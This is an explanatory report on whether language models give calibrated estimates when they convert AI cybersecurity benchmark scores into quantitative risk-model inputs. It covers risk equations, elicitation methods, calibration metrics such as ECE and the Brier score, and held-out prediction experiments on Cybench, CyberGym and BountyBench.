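# Testing whether language models are calibrated when they turn AI benchmark scores into risk estimates

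## How a benchmark score becomes a number in a risk model

A quantitative risk model for artificial intelligence (AI) estimates the harm that people could do with an AI system's help, such as the expected yearly damage, in dollars, from one kind of cyberattack. Researchers calculate that number from smaller ones, many of which aren't in any database, such as how many criminal groups would attempt the attack, or how often one step of it would work if the attackers had an AI that solves a given share of the problems in a standard test. Researchers traditionally ask human experts for these estimates, and now also ask language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The *estimator* is the language model, or panel of language models, that produces the estimates. The *subject agent* is the AI system whose test score appears in the question, and it can be a different system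 from the estimator.

An estimator has good *calibration* if, over many predictions, the rates it predicts match the rates people observe. This is hard to check when nobody can observe the quantity being estimated, as is usual in risk modelling. Much of the work on this problem concerns cyberattacks, for which the research organisation SaferAI has built nine risk models.

### The risk equation

AI companies at present mostly manage risk through thresholds. A company measures what its model can do, and a result above some line triggers safeguards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that this leaves the risk itself unmeasured, so nobody can say how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. They want AI to follow nuclear power and aviation, where risk assessment became quantitative over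 time. For each attack scenario they multiply four *risk factors*:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

As an invented example, suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 25 per group and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage doubles to $40 million, although neither change looks large by itself.

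The probability of success is the factor that the modellers break down furthest. They use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as initial access (getting into the victim's network) and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others). For each scenario they keep the tactics whose failure would sink the whole attack. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ stand for success at those steps and *B* for the AI's benchmark score, then

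P(attack succeeds | *B*) = P(*s*₁ | *B*) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *B*) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *s*ₙ₋₁, *B*)

Each term is the answer to a question of the form "given that the previous step worked, and given an AI with this score, how likely is this step to work?" In principle, every step depends on all the earlier ones. But an attack that fails at any step fails altogether, so success at the previous step implies success at all the steps before it. The modellers therefore mention only the previous step, which keeps the question short. Some steps can be completed in two independent ways, such as tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. If these work with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance that at least one works is *p* + *q* − *pq*.

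The modellers simplify by assuming that each step either works or fails. They also ignore the link between the success rate and the number of attackers, though one would expect an easier crime to attract more criminals. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off in splitting a risk into parts. Narrow questions are easier to answer and show where the risk comes from. But an expert who judges a whole attack at once can allow for routes that no diagram includes, and experts who judge the parts may each picture a different attack, so that multiplying their answers gives a result that fits none of those attacks.

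Other researchers ask respondents for the final risk estimate directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% assuming language models had reached several stated capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, respondents' median probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that a particular cyber capability would become widely available.

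### Baselines and benchmarks

Both routes start from a *baseline*, the value of a risk factor when attackers get no useful help from AI. For the cyber models, SaferAI's researchers drew baselines from threat reports, police and government data, and past cases, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. An outside specialist reviewed each model. To test whether this kind of review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

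*Uplift* is the change from the baseline when AI of a stated capability is available. Modellers state that capability using a *risk indicator*, a measurement on which the estimate can depend. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive, and their results become outdated as new AI systems replace the ones tested. Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring, are cheap to run on every new system. Murray and colleagues reviewed two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. They rejected most of the others because the tasks were multiple-choice questions or because a language model marked the answers.

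The first benchmark, Cybench, has 40 "capture-the-flag" tasks, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks a deliberately flawed program or cipher to find hidden text. Cybench measures each task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed to solve it, which ranges from a few minutes to more than 24 hours. The second, BountyBench, uses 40 real vulnerabilities in 25 software systems, for which companies or projects paid a reward (a "bug bounty"). An agent can be asked to detect, exploit or patch each one. BountyBench has no reliable difficulty measure, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks by four methods, merged the rankings and asked a security expert to check part of the result.

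A third benchmark, CyberGym, matters for testing estimators, although the SaferAI models don't use it. It covers 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, and for each one the agent must write a working demonstration that exploits the flaw. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) collects published success rates for 20 agents on Cybench, 23 on CyberGym and 10 on BountyBench, with separate BountyBench rates for detecting, exploiting and patching.

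### One probability, from baseline to uplift

SaferAI first tried the conversion on a single step, in the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). In the study's scenario, a crime group has already used targeted phishing emails to get into the systems of a large American company, and now has to develop and deploy malware there. Professional forecasters in an earlier study had put the baseline probability of success at 25%. The researchers gave this figure to cybersecurity experts and showed them five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty, with fastest human times of 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. For each task, the experts estimated how likely the crime group would be to succeed if that were the hardest task the AI could solve.

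In the later methodology paper, Murray and colleagues define the supposition to mean that the AI solves this task more than nine times out of ten, solves easier tasks too, and mostly fails on harder ones. Experts should then consider what else such an AI could do, rather than focus only on this task.

One expert in the pilot settled on 28% for the 7-minute task, 45% for the 42-minute task, 40% for the 123-minute task and 60% for the 244-minute task. The drop from 45% to 40% contradicts the exercise's assumption that an AI that can do the third task can also do the second. The expert gave the lower estimate because the third task seemed more tedious than creative, and so weaker evidence of useful skill. That is a reasonable view of the task, but it effectively rejects the difficulty ranking that the question assumes.

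For the AI systems of the time, the experts estimated 30–35%, an uplift of 5 to 10 percentage points. A model that multiplies its factors uses the ratio of the new estimate to the old one, here 1.2 to 1.4, so expected damage would rise by 20 to 40% if everything else stayed the same. For an AI that could solve practically all of Cybench, the estimates were 40–65%. Much of that spread came from disagreement about how far success at puzzles carries over to real malware work. The estimates also come from few people. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question.

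Developers usually publish the percentage of tasks a model solved, but the experts were asked about the hardest task a model can solve. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate the hardest task from the percentage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, or about 20. The Cybench repository holds 42 tasks, two more than the original paper, so the researchers counted the five that Anthropic had not run as failures and got 48%. They then assumed that the 20 solved tasks were the 20 easiest, the hardest of which took humans 45 minutes. The nearest task at or below that level for which the estimator had given values took humans 43 minutes. The human experts had judged fewer tasks, and the nearest of theirs took 11 minutes. The same benchmark score therefore represents quite different levels of ability in the two versions of the risk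 model.

The BountyBench conversion is rougher. The best agent that Murray and colleagues knew of had detected five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their list of 47 tasks ordered by difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers took the 14th task as the hardest the agent could do. This treats an agent that solved five tasks as if it had solved the fourteen easiest, most of which it had failed. The procedure is imperfect, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

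### Why researchers turned to language models

The pilot was a small case of *elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements, with reasons, from experts. The classic procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts first give estimates and written reasons independently. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where they agree and differ, the experts revise, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle. SaferAI uses a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It has two rounds of estimates, with a discussion between them to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. The experts don't have to reach a consensus, because the organisers combine their final answers mathematically. To try to curb overconfidence, the method asks each expert for four numbers per quantity, which are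 a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds.

Eliciting estimates from experts properly is slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months and that the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. One American assessment of five nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took years.

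SaferAI met the same difficulty on a smaller scale when it moved from the pilot to a complete model. The scenario was a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company by a group of about ten professionals. Each expert had to estimate ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability, giving a range and a written reason for each of the 50 estimates, and then complete a second round. To save effort, the researchers had already left out any step whose baseline probability was 85% or more. They approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates across all nine scenarios, and for the other eight they used an estimator for uplift instead of asking human experts.

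Claude Sonnet 4.5 is prompted with five *personas*, each a written description of an imaginary security professional. One persona in the methodology paper is a "red team operator" (someone companies hire to attack their own systems) who is practical and strongly concerned with stealth. The personas are meant to produce some of the variety of opinion that a human panel would have.

The estimator then receives the baseline figures for the risk factor and a description of the benchmark task. These descriptions are often only a sentence or a paragraph long, so the estimator first works out what the task involves by breaking it into the actions needed to solve it and judging how difficult they are. Next it makes a first estimate of the uplift, considers how wide the range around it should be and what the ends of that range would imply in practice, and gives final values with reasons. Each persona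 answers once. The researchers tried showing the personas the panel's combined answers and asking again, as in a real Delphi study, but dropped the second round because it did not noticeably improve the estimates. Finally, one human expert read through all the uplift values to pick out implausible ones.

Lorenz and Fritz stay closer to the original method. Their panel also has five personas, but when they reproduce a human study they run two rounds, with a language model as mediator summarising the first round for the second. They see advantages beyond saving time and money. An analyst can remove one piece of evidence and rerun the panel to find out how much it mattered, or rerun it when new evidence arrives, whereas few organisations have the budget to call a human panel back.

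Both designs use the language model's answers in the rest of the calculation just as they would use human answers. SaferAI fits a probability distribution to each estimate and its range, then repeatedly draws values from these distributions and multiplies them through the risk equation to get a distribution for the yearly damage. No step in this procedure checks whether an estimate is well founded or only a plausible-sounding guess.

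### Why nobody can simply check the answers

For most risk factors, we cannot check the estimates against the true values. Attackers do not publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet about attacks or never notice them, so even the baselines rest on incomplete data. Uplift is even harder to check, because nobody can run a controlled experiment on real criminals or spies, and many of the questions concern an AI that does not yet exist.

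Waiting does not help much either. If a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by June, we know in June whether it passed. A risk factor, as Lorenz and Fritz point out, is a rate under stated conditions, and a single successful attack is compatible with a true rate of 20% or of 80%. Estimating the rate from events would require many attacks under the same conditions, but AI systems and defences keep changing.

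Researchers do sometimes measure uplift. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* concerns a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on biology laboratory tasks. Of those who had only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks in time, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models from the summer of 2025. A trial like this provides ground truth for only one factor and one generation of AI, while a single cyber risk model needs values for ten factors at five levels of capability.

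So researchers test the estimator on other quantities that resemble risk factors but have known values. Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on these substitutes as a necessary condition for a reliable estimator, though meeting it doesn't prove that an estimator is reliable. Benchmark scores are convenient substitutes because they are success rates of AI systems on security tasks and have already been measured.

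## What calibration means for a predicted success rate

If an estimator predicts that an agent will solve 30% of a benchmark's tasks and the agent solves 36%, the prediction is wrong by six percentage points. One such miss tells us about accuracy in one case, whereas calibration concerns many cases taken together. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call a forecaster calibrated if events with a forecast of about 80% turn out to happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other forecast value. For success rates the condition is

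E[*q* | *p*] = *p*

where *p* is the predicted rate, *q* is the observed rate, and the left side is the average of *q* over all cases with the prediction *p*. If an estimator predicts 30% for fifty different agents, their scores should average 30%, although some of them may score 15% and others 45%. Weather forecasters, who developed much of this theory, call the same property "reliability".

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, use "calibration" differently, to mean that a model does better on the questions it is more confident about. This sense is too weak for risk models because the risk equation multiplies the estimates themselves. An estimator that ranks questions perfectly would still double the expected damage if all its success probabilities were twice the true values.

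An invented example with four agents shows how predictions can have one of these properties without another. All figures except the correlation are percentages or percentage points. We assume the same pattern repeats over hundreds of agents, so that chance can be ignored.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Average miss | Correlation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
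| Actual score | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | | | |
| Estimator A | 40 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 30 | 1.00 | 30 |
| Estimator B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 | undefined | 0 |
| Estimator C | 15 | 15 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 0.95 | 0 |

Estimator A ranks the agents perfectly but is badly calibrated. Estimator B predicts the average success rate, 30%, for every agent. It is perfectly calibrated, because the agents do average 30%. It is also useless, since a risk model built on its predictions would show the same risk for the weakest AI as for the strongest. B lacks *resolution*, the ability to tell cases apart. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. Estimator C is calibrated and has most of A's resolution.

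A's fault is easier to repair than B's. Subtracting 30 from each of A's predictions makes them all exact, while no adjustment to B's single answer will separate the agents. Zhu and Ebert state as a general rule for weather forecasts that statistical correction can fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. However, working out that 30 is the right amount to subtract requires known scores, which nobody has for most risk factors.

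### Three kinds of target

The simplest target is an event that either happens or doesn't. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) had language models forecast 1,367 real events, mostly sports results, that people were betting on in prediction markets. The ground truth is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A single outcome is very little evidence of whether a 60% forecast was well calibrated, so a test of calibration needs many events. The 1,367 events produced 72,136 yes-or-no questions, because one event can have many, such as one for each team that might win a championship.

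A benchmark score is a measured rate, such as 8 tasks solved out of 40. Here the ground truth is a fraction, so we can calculate the error of each prediction on its own. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the theory of calibration from yes-or-no events to predictions of this kind. "Ground truth" can mean either the published score or the rate at which the agent would succeed over many runs and many similar tasks, which the published score only approximates.

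Most risk factors are conditional rates, which have no available ground truth. Lorenz and Fritz add that an analyst can keep varying the assumptions indefinitely, so there is no single fixed rate.

### The scores

Let *pᵢ* be the predicted and *qᵢ* the observed success rate of agent *i*, with *m* agents in all. The simplest score is the average size of the miss:

mean absolute error = (1/*m*) Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

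Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely predictions and scores follow a straight line:

*r* = Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)(*qᵢ* − *q̄*) / √[Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*qᵢ* − *q̄*)²]

where *p̄* and *q̄* are the averages. It equals 1 for any rising straight line, however steep and wherever it starts, which is why estimator A gets full marks. A related measure, Kendall's *τ*, uses only the order. It is the share of pairs of agents that the estimator puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

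For calibration we would ideally group together all cases with the same prediction. Estimators rarely give exactly the same number twice, so researchers sort the predictions into *bins*, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compare averages within each bin. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_b (*N_b*/*N*) |*p̄_b* − *q̄_b*|

Here *p̄_b* and *q̄_b* are the average predicted and observed rates in bin *b*, *N_b* is the number of task results in that bin, and *N* is the total. Lorenz and Fritz use ten bins of equal width. On a single benchmark they count the same number of tasks for every agent, so each bin's weight is its share of the agents.

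Errors in opposite directions cancel when the predictions fall in the same bin. Suppose an estimator predicts 22% and 28% for two agents that score 32% and 18%. The mean absolute error is 10 points, but the average prediction and the average score are both 25%, so the ECE is zero. If every bin held only one agent, the ECE would equal the mean absolute error. A low ECE can therefore mean that the estimator has no systematic bias, or it can result partly from many agents sharing a bin.

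The Brier score, which comes from event forecasting, is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is the outcome, 1 or 0. Lower is better. Yang and colleagues explain its advantage with two imaginary forecasters and an event whose true probability is 60%. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob 100%. Both expect the event to happen, so both are right 60% of the time and accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The average absolute gap between forecast and outcome is 0.48 for Alice and 0.40 for Bob, which ranks Bob higher. The expected Brier score is 0.24 for Alice and 0.40 for Bob, which ranks Alice higher. The Brier score is *proper*, meaning that a forecaster can't do better on average than by stating the true probability.

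To apply the Brier score to a benchmark, one counts each task as an event to which the estimator has assigned the probability *p*. The agent solves a share *q* of the tasks, each contributing (1 − *p*)², and fails the rest, each contributing *p*². The average is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

If an agent solves 20% of the tasks and an estimator predicted 25%, the estimator's Brier score is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.05² = 0.16 + 0.0025 = 0.1625. Only 0.0025 of this, about 1.5%, comes from the error in the prediction. An estimator that predicted exactly 20% would still score 0.16, because a single rate for all the tasks doesn't show which ones the agent will solve.

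Raw Brier scores are therefore a poor way to compare benchmarks. A perfect prediction for an agent that scores 50% gets 0.25, while a prediction of 30% for an agent that scores 10% gets 0.13 despite being 20 points off. GPT-5.1, one of the estimators that Lorenz and Fritz tested, has a Brier score of 0.146 on Cybench and a seemingly better 0.128 on CyberGym. But the agents' published success rates alone account for about 0.143 of the first score and 0.121 of the second. The part due to wrong predictions is roughly 0.003 on Cybench and 0.006 on CyberGym, so GPT-5.1 predicted less accurately on CyberGym.

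### Splitting the Brier score into parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate calibration from resolution within the Brier score. Suppose the forecaster uses only *K* different values. Let *n_k* be the number of times it issues the value *p_k*, *N* the total number of forecasts, *q̄_k* the observed frequency in the cases with that forecast, and *q̄* the frequency overall. Then

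Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ_k (*n_k*/*N*)(*p_k* − *q̄_k*)²

resolution = Σ_k (*n_k*/*N*)(*q̄_k* − *q̄*)²

uncertainty = *q̄*(1 − *q̄*)

The name "reliability" is confusing because a high value is bad. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a more intuitive account of the terms. Reliability is how much the score improves when each forecast is replaced with the frequency observed for forecasts of that value. Resolution is how much better these corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast of the overall average, and uncertainty is the score of that constant forecast.

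In the invented example the average score is 30%, so the uncertainty is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for all three estimators.

| | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 0.0900 | 0.0250 | 0.2750 |
| Estimator B | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 |
| Estimator C | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 |

A ranks perfectly but does worse than B, which can't rank at all. After the 30-point correction, A would score 0.185, the best of the three.

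The Brier score measures more than calibration, so a forecaster can be better calibrated than another and still have a worse Brier score. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was better calibrated than betting market prices, with an ECE of 0.041 compared with 0.069, but had a slightly worse Brier score, at 0.194 compared with 0.187.

Lorenz and Fritz apply the decomposition to their two frontier estimators, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, with all three benchmarks pooled. Reliability is 0.006, resolution 0.040 and uncertainty 0.163, so these estimators gain far more by distinguishing between agents than they lose through miscalibration. About 95% of the pooled task results come from CyberGym, so the other two benchmarks hardly affect these figures.

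When forecasts take many different values, researchers have to bin them first, and the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Siegert traces the mismatch to the binning, which in effect replaces each forecast with the average of its bin and decomposes the score of these new forecasts. The observed frequencies used for the correction also come from the same data as the score. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that this makes the score one could reach by recalibrating look better than it is.

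### The truth is noisy too

All these scores compare a prediction with a published benchmark result, which is itself partly a matter of luck. If an agent has the same chance *q* of solving each of *n* tasks, independently of the others, its score follows a binomial distribution with standard error

√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

For an agent with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 7.9 points on Cybench's 40 tasks and 1.3 points on CyberGym's 1,507. Even a perfect estimator would therefore often look wrong on a small benchmark. If we substitute the agents' published rates for their unknown true rates, the standard error formula implies that someone who knew every true rate would still miss the Cybench scores by 4 to 5 points on average. GPT-5.1's mean absolute error on Cybench was 4.5 points, so under this simple model of the noise, a better estimator could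 hardly achieve a lower error.

The formula has known weaknesses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examine the usual 95% error bar, which extends 1.96 standard errors to each side and relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). In their simulations with 100 questions, these error bars contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when the score is 0% or 100%, because the standard error is then zero. In BountyBench's detection tasks, four of the ten agents found nothing in 40 attempts, and the formula gives them an error bar of zero width, as if we could be certain that they will never detect anything. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 0% to about 9%.

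Tasks are also not always independent. Bowyer and colleagues discuss reading tests with several questions about one passage, where an agent that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Similarly, many of CyberGym's vulnerabilities come from the same project, and an agent that handles one project's code well may solve several tasks there. Such correlation would make the noise larger than 1.3 points.

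For repeated runs on the same tasks, the formula errs in the other direction, overstating the variation. An agent that always solves the same 20 of 40 tasks and never solves the others will score 50% on every run. Real agents fall between this case and the formula's prediction. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyses 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, and reports that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Some of this variation remained even at "temperature 0", a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's answers. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make programs run faster, reports three runs for each of eight agents. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, although the ranking changed little. If an estimator is tested against the score from a single run, some of its measured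 error may come from this variation.

### Could chance explain the calibration error?

Noise pushes the ECE up because the formula adds absolute values, so chance deviations in different bins can't cancel. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that even a perfectly calibrated model gets a value above zero. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* with a simulated image classifier built to be perfectly calibrated. They drew samples of 200 predictions, sorted them into 15 bins, and repeatedly found large calibration errors. They suggest reading the E in ECE as "estimated" instead of "expected".

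An ECE of 3 points therefore means little until we know what a perfectly calibrated estimator would have got on the same benchmark. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced a way to find out for weather forecasts, and Lorenz and Fritz use a version of it for their panels of language models:

1. Take the estimator's actual predictions and assume that each is exactly the agent's true success rate.
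2. Simulate a benchmark result for every agent. If the prediction was 25% and the benchmark has 40 tasks, draw 40 random outcomes with a 25% chance of success each. One draw might give 8 successes (20%), another 13 (32.5%).
3. Calculate the ECE between the predictions and these simulated results, with the same bins as before.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and see where the real ECE falls among the simulated ones.

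On BountyBench and Cybench, the range holding the central 95% of values simulated from chance alone had an upper limit of 3.7 to 4.8 points, depending on the estimator. The real values for all five estimators fell within their ranges. GPT-5.1 on Cybench came closest to the limit, with 10% of the simulated values at least as large as the real one. On CyberGym the upper limit was only 0.6 points, and all five estimators exceeded it, with values from 2.1 to 4.5 points. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that miscalibration on CyberGym is small but detectable.

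Passing on the two small benchmarks is weak evidence of good calibration, because with a limit of about 4 points the test could easily miss a real bias of 2 or 3 points. Failing on CyberGym is also weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems, because Step 1 assumes that every prediction is exactly right, while calibration only requires predictions to be right on average. Estimator C in the invented example is perfectly calibrated but 5 points off for every agent, and with only a few agents in each bin it could also fail this test.

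Suppose an unbiased estimator's predictions on CyberGym miss by 5 points on average and are as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the 23 agents are also spread over the bins as their actual scores are, with eleven below 10% and between one and four in each of the other occupied bins. By a rough calculation, the misses would cancel only partly, and the estimator would typically get an ECE of about 2.4 points. GPT-5.1 got 2.6 and Claude Opus 4.1 got 2.2, which is about what one would expect from unbiased estimators with ordinary errors.

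### Few predictions and arbitrary bins

The pooled data of Lorenz and Fritz contain 36,661 task results but only 73 published success rates: 30 on BountyBench, 20 on Cybench and 23 on CyberGym. An estimator makes one prediction for each rate, so adding tasks makes the observed rates more precise without increasing the number of predictions.

Even these 73 are not fully independent, although the simulation assumes they are. Nine of the 20 Cybench agents are versions of Claude, for instance, and an estimator that is wrong about how fast Claude improves may make the same mistake on several of them.

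Twenty predictions are too few to fill ten bins well. If we sort the Cybench agents by their actual scores, three bins are empty and another three hold one agent each. In a bin with one agent, the "calibration error" is only the prediction error for that agent.

The ECE also depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Suppose an estimator predicts 29% and 31% for two agents that score 39% and 21%. With bins ten points wide, the predictions fall in different bins and the ECE is 10 points. With bins twenty points wide, they share a bin and the ECE is zero. Dimitriadis and colleagues found the same instability in 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, where changing the number of bins from 9 to 10 to 11 drastically changed how well calibrated the forecasts appeared.

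Roelofs and colleagues find that bins with equal numbers of predictions give a less biased estimate of calibration error than bins of equal width, and that the best number of bins grows with the amount of data. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) subtracts an estimate of the bias. The usual method needs data in proportion to the number of bins, but the corrected method needs it only in proportion to the square root of that number.

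Dimitriadis and colleagues use a method that sets the bins from the data, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the boundaries. It sorts the predictions and assumes that higher predictions should go with higher observed rates. Wherever the observed rate falls instead, it merges the neighbouring cases and averages them, repeating this until no reversals are left. Each merged group becomes a bin.

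## Predicting a hidden score within one benchmark

In their main experiment, a *held-out prediction*, Lorenz and Fritz hide one known score and ask the estimator to predict it from the others. On Cybench, for example, the estimator receives the success rates of 19 agents and the name of a twentieth whose rate is missing. Most agents come with a sentence or two of description. The prediction is the average of the five personas' answers. The researchers repeat this for every agent, hiding one score at a time.

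They did this for 20 agents on Cybench and 23 on CyberGym. BountyBench has scores for ten agents on three task types, so hiding one score at a time yields 30 predictions. For each of these, the estimator can also see the same agent's scores on the other two task types.

Lorenz and Fritz tested five estimators. Two of them, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were among the strongest models of 2025. The other three, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, are open-weight models, which anyone can download. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 made predictions that correlated with actual scores at 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the benchmark, and missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Their calibration errors were 1.6 to 4.1 points. For all five estimators, the comparison with chance described earlier found miscalibration only on CyberGym, where it was small, so reasonable calibration on this task doesn't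 seem to require a frontier model.

For comparison, the researchers calculated the error from always guessing the average of the other agents' scores. It was 12.3 points on BountyBench (averaging within a task type), 16.7 on CyberGym and 20.0 on Cybench. The two frontier estimators had much smaller errors. All their predictions on the three benchmarks, including the variants described below, took 2,920 calls and cost only about $350.

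These figures come from the revised version of the paper. The first version, from February 2026, had only 16 Cybench agents and reported different figures. The published Cybench score used as ground truth for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed between versions, from 55% to 60%, a difference about as large as the estimators' typical error.

### Taking away the names

Lorenz and Fritz ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes parts of the input, to see what the estimators were relying on. When they hid the agents' names, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and to −0.22 and −0.40 on the other two. Most of the gain in accuracy came from adding the names back.

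The negative correlations are mostly a side effect of hiding one score at a time. Without names or descriptions, nothing distinguishes the hidden agent from the rest, so a sensible guess is near the average of the visible scores. That average is lower when the hidden agent is better. On Cybench, the other 19 agents average 24.7% when the best agent (93%) is hidden and 29.3% when the worst (5%) is hidden. Always guessing this average would give a correlation of exactly −1, so a somewhat negative correlation is expected from an estimator that can't tell the agents apart.

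The ablation shows that the visible numbers alone are not enough. It does not establish that the estimators reason about the evidence they receive rather than remembering answers or matching patterns, although Lorenz and Fritz took it as a sign of this in the first version of the paper. An estimator that had memorised the results would also need the models' names to look them up, so it would fail in the same way when they were hidden. An estimator can also use a model's name without thinking about cybersecurity, by judging where that model stands among the others.

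In an example from the first version, one persona was asked to predict GPT-4o's Cybench score. It placed GPT-4o below Claude Sonnet 4.5 and probably below Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but clearly above OpenAI's o3-mini, which had scored 22.5%. It settled on about 30%, but GPT-4o actually scored 12.5%, well below o3-mini. The persona based its estimate on comparisons with other familiar models and did not consider what Cybench tasks require. The panel's predictions were usually much closer.

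### Why the BountyBench correlation is flattering

On BountyBench, the frontier estimators' correlations were 0.95 and 0.97 when all 30 predictions were pooled. Within task types, the correlation drops to 0.71.

The difference arises because the three task types vary so much in difficulty. The ten agents average 3% on detection, 44% on exploitation and 58% on patching, so a missing detection score is probably close to zero. Suppose someone guesses each missing score by averaging the other nine agents' scores on the same task type, without using any information about the agent itself. These guesses correlate with the true scores at 0.79 over the whole table, but at −1 within each task type, because the higher an agent's score is, the lower the average of the other nine.

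The within-type figure is closer to what a risk modeller needs, because the modeller asks how much more likely a particular attack step becomes when the AI improves. It is also a harder test, because detection scores range only from 0 to 12.5% and each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 points, so one lucky find can change the agents' ranking.

General ability does not determine the ranking on BountyBench either. OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of the vulnerabilities inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, and 35% inside a simpler research agent. An estimator that knew only how capable o3 is could not tell these two cases apart. However, the estimators could see that another model also scored 90% inside Codex CLI, and the tool's description mentions patching as a strength.

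### Would a simpler method do as well?

All the agents on Cybench face the same 40 tasks, so the visible scores already show how hard those tasks are, and a forecaster only has to judge how good the hidden agent is compared with the others. Someone who knew the other agents' scores and the hidden agent's exact rank could guess the midpoint between the scores just below and just above it, or the nearest score if it ranked first or last. Applied to the published scores of the 20 Cybench agents, this method misses by 2.3 points on average, and on CyberGym it misses by 1.4 points. No real forecaster has a perfect ranking, but GPT-5.1 came close. Its Kendall's *τ* of 0.91 on Cybench means that it put roughly 95% of the pairs of agents in the right order.

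An estimator can therefore achieve a low error in this test without understanding the tasks. The low error could still reflect good judgement about the agents, unless some simple rule does equally well. Guessing the average is a very weak baseline because it makes the same prediction for Llama 3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Lorenz and Fritz did not compare their estimators with a regression on the agents' release dates or on a *general capability factor*, a single number per agent that accounts for much of its performance on many benchmarks.

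Release dates are public, so a crude version of the first comparison is easy to make. Each Cybench agent's predicted score is the midpoint between the scores of the agents released just before and after it.

| Method on Cybench | Average miss (points) |
|---|---|
| Average of the other 19 agents | 20.0 |
| Midpoint between neighbours by release date | 8 to 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 as estimator | 4.9 |
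| GPT-5.1 as estimator | 4.5 |
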